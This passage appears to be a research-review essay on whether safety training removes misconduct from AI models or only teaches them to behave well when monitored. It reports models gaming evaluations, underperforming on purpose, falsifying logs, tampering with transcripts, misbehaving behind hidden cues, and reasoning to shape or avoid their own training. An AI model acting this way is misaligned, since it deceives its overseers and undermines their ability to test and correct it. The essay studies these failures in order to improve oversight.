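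Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that training by reward can even favor the conditional policy. In their example, an agent negotiates deals by email and must keep the messages it reads private. An agent that never leaks a message and one that leaks only when nobody would notice earn the same reward wherever the developer's checks work. But when only a leak can close a deal and the checks would miss the leak, the conditional agent closes the deal and collects the reward. If this happens in 10 of 1,000 training episodes and each deal earns one point, the conditional agent earns 10 points more than the agent that never leaks.

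One objection is that "never leak" is a simpler rule, since the agent doesn't have to estimate whether anyone would notice. Baum and colleagues answer that models can already recognize many tests before this training begins, so the conditional rule adds little complexity. They add that a preference for simplicity decides only between policies that earn about the same reward. Their answer depends on how often an unnoticed violation is the only way to complete a training task, and they leave that as an empirical question. They don't claim that any particular model follows the conditional policy.

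The argument is weaker for training on corrected transcripts, because it never rewards a successful violation. The transcripts just don't show what the model does when it is unobserved.

#### Which policy does training select?

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) clearly demonstrates this kind of selection in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. The model was taught to play two characters about equally often. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions differ only in their label. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always played Alice.

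In another version, three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 character dominant, and then training on questions from 2026 did the same for the 2026 character. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero, which the setup guaranteed because no character answered questions from that year. A real model might also contain an "always good" policy, which would earn the same reward as "good when watched" and compete with it.

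Barzdukas and colleagues analyze such ties in an idealized mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has an adjustable score ηᵢ, a weight wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ) and an average reward rᵢ. If r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, gradient training changes the scores at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

When two policies earn the maximum reward, the one with the larger weight grows faster. Suppose a model starts with 70% of the weight on open misconduct, 20% on "good when watched" and 10% on "always good". By the time training has reduced open misconduct to 1%, "good when watched" has about 93% of the weight and "always good" about 6%. If the last two starting weights were swapped, "always good" would end up with about 93%. Under the replicator equation from earlier, the two would keep their original ratio of 2 to 1. Real networks don't have explicit weights on policies, but in both calculations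 the model's tendencies before the repair determine which of the two policies ends up with more weight.

#### An experiment with monitored training

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic case. They gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, four traits that ordinary training might produce: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, a readiness to act on probabilities, and knowledge of how monitoring works. Its training data contained no examples of behaving differently when unwatched. They then used reinforcement learning to enforce company rules that made the model less helpful to users. Every training episode included a file indicating that someone was monitoring the session.

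The table gives the difference between how often the model followed each rule with and without monitoring, averaged over four training runs.

| Company rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the expensive plan, whatever the user needs | 10 points | 95 points |
| Pass questions on sensitive subjects to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |
| Skip fixing code errors for users who don't pay | 1 point | 61 points |

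Before this training, the model rarely followed the rules even when monitored (in 1% to 19% of episodes), so the training did not teach it to break rules in private. The training taught it to follow the rules under monitoring, and much of that compliance did not carry over to unmonitored sessions. In two of the three environments, a control model without the implanted goals showed no compliance gap between monitored and unmonitored sessions after the same training. In the third it showed some gap, but its reasoning was mostly about following company policy rather than avoiding detection.

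The conditional behavior also spread between tasks. Models trained on one rule had average gaps of 42 to 92 points when tested on the others. This supports the idea that one aim can connect different behaviors, but the training spread the condition along with the good behavior.

This result may not generalize far, for several reasons. The researchers worded the requests to produce as much reasoning about oversight as possible, and the company documents stated that a violation could halt the model's deployment. In some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, so longer training might have made compliance unconditional. The result appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models. The "misconduct" was helping users more than the company allowed, and training might affect a harmful aim differently. On a separate test, in which a model could misreport a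 recommendation to replace it, the same training reduced misreporting from 13% to between 4.5% and 11%.

### Broad misconduct behind a narrow cue

A model can learn a broad persona that appears only under a narrow condition. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on harmless facts about Hitler, marked with a formatting cue. The other 97% of the training data was ordinary. The models became broadly misaligned, but only when the cue was present. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether the ordinary data had taught the models to show the persona only with the cue.

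Saxena fine-tuned three models only on harmful advice, and every training example included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The test questions were general, such as what the model would do as a world leader. The table shows the share of misaligned answers without the instruction and then with it.

| Model | Medical advice | Sports advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
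| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% → 22.8% | 2.5% → 25.0% | 16.3% → 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% → 13.0% | 1.3% → 8.8% | 13.8% → 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% → 12.2% | 2.5% → 26.3% | 6.3% → 32.5% |

Saxena calls this effect semantic containment and concludes that it doesn't require a mixture of good and bad data. Adding good medical examples without the tags hardly changed the results. But all three models had learned to act as ordinary assistants before the experiment, presumably from conversations without these tags, so the contrast may have come from that earlier training.

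Containment was much weaker for financial advice. Zhao and colleagues also found that a persona learned from risky financial advice spread well beyond prompts containing the code used in training. Saxena suggests that financial ideas overlap more with general knowledge, which makes the harmful advice harder to isolate. The medical version of the Qwen model would be the hardest to repair without the cue, because it showed no misconduct to correct when asked ordinary questions.

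Approximate versions of the cue also triggered misaligned answers. One Qwen model gave them 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% with a close paraphrase and 10.0% with a vaguer one. Another model had learned to misbehave when told to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck", but misbehaved more often with "it quacks like a duck" (23.8% versus 17.5%). A developer with a rough idea of the cue could therefore bring out the persona and write corrections for it. We don't know whether those corrections would remove the persona. They might only teach the model to recognize the exact cue, as adversarial training did with the sleeper agents.

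### Evidence from training closer to practice

Models have also misbehaved conditionally without anyone designing a cue for it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied misalignment that arose when models learned to cheat in production reinforcement learning. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* describes this misalignment as often covert or dependent on context, with models that looked aligned in safety evaluations but pursued misaligned goals elsewhere. Not every large training run produces it. OpenAI used some of the same tests on a version of its reasoning model o3 from before safety training, after a run with very little successful cheating, and found no misaligned answers.

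In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly underperforming or hiding what it had done. According to Baum and colleagues, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, though a few serious failures remained. The model also mentioned being in a test more often, in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, and they found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common.

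Stated awareness of being tested can't explain most of o3's improvement. It rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if every additional case had prevented a covert action, that would account for less than a fifth of the fall. But the figures can't rule out that o3 also recognized tests without mentioning it.

In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI studied a wider category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how a task is graded or overseen. Metagaming increased during o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The table compares a late version from that stage with the released model.

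| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperform because a high score would block deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the log test, the misconduct nearly disappeared, but so did the model's written reasoning about oversight. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or only to stop writing that reasoning down. In the deployment test, misconduct became more common despite the safety training. A developer who had used only the log test would have judged the repair very differently.

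More recent models respond more clearly to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. The sentence may also have reminded the model to behave well, rather than made it expect to be caught.

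Models don't always behave better when they are aware of being tested. Baum and colleagues cite work in which this awareness rarely changed what models did, and the changes it did cause varied in direction. Models can also be wrong about what is being checked. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, many OpenAI agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts because they expected the scoring system to read them, though apparently no such check existed.

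#### Models that reason about their own training

To protect an aim from training, a model would have to consider how training might change it. In the Apollo Research report *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found such reasoning in ordinary evaluations that mentioned neither training nor future models. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and considered this when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning.

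In these examples, the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals. OpenAI has also seen this reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some cases that model avoided behavior that training might reinforce, and in others it considered that possibility but went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

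These reports don't show that a model has successfully resisted a repair. A model probably has more opportunity to resist during reinforcement learning than during training on written corrections, because in reinforcement learning it produces the behavior that training then rewards, whereas the developer chooses the replies in written corrections. But the model could still learn to give those replies only in situations that resemble the removal set.

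### What to conclude when a behavior vanishes from tests

If a few examples make a behavior disappear, the developer can conclude that the model now behaves well on prompts like the test prompts. If the behavior also disappears on subjects outside the removal set, the examples probably weakened something that those subjects share. Neither result is much evidence of how the model behaves on prompts with an unknown cue or in situations that the model classifies as having no oversight.

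For accidental habits, the most useful extra check is a broad search such as SURF, followed by corrections in which the suspicious feature appears alongside good conduct. For a persona triggered by a cue, the developer can vary the format and context of the test prompts. Tests for a concealed aim need to vary what the model believes about oversight, for example by running the same task with and without signs of monitoring, both before and after the repair. If misconduct decreases only in the monitored version, the repair has probably taught the model to behave well only when it thinks it is being monitored.

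Good behavior in a disguised test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have recognized the test. Suppose a model is equally likely to be "always good" or "good only when watched", and the second kind would recognize half of all disguised tests and misbehave in the rest. If it recognizes each test independently, ten passes make the odds about 1,000 to 1 in favor of "always good". But if all ten tests share the same giveaway, so that it recognizes either all of them or none, the odds are only 2 to 1. Ten passes are therefore much better evidence when separate teams built the tests in different ways than when the tests are variations on a single design.

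Baum and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that no behavioral test can show that a model behaves well when unobserved, because no test can confirm that the model didn't recognize it as a test. They are right that passing such tests isn't proof, but passing varied tests can still raise the probability of good behavior enough to affect a decision about release. A failure is more informative, because it shows directly that the good behavior is conditional. The developer should keep some disguised tests out of training, since a model trained on them may learn to tell them from real use.

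Højmark and Newman recommend studying models throughout training, not just at the end. Earlier versions might reveal reasoning about oversight that the final model no longer writes down. If that reasoning and the misconduct disappear at the same time, as in o3's log test, the developer has a specific reason to run more disguised tests before trusting the repair.

Baum and colleagues also suggest rewarding a model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, so that it has less to gain by cheating. They recommend making serious violations, such as deleting data or transferring funds without approval, technically impossible instead of relying on the model to avoid them. This works even if the developer hasn't found every condition under which the model might misbehave, but only for actions the developer can specify in advance.
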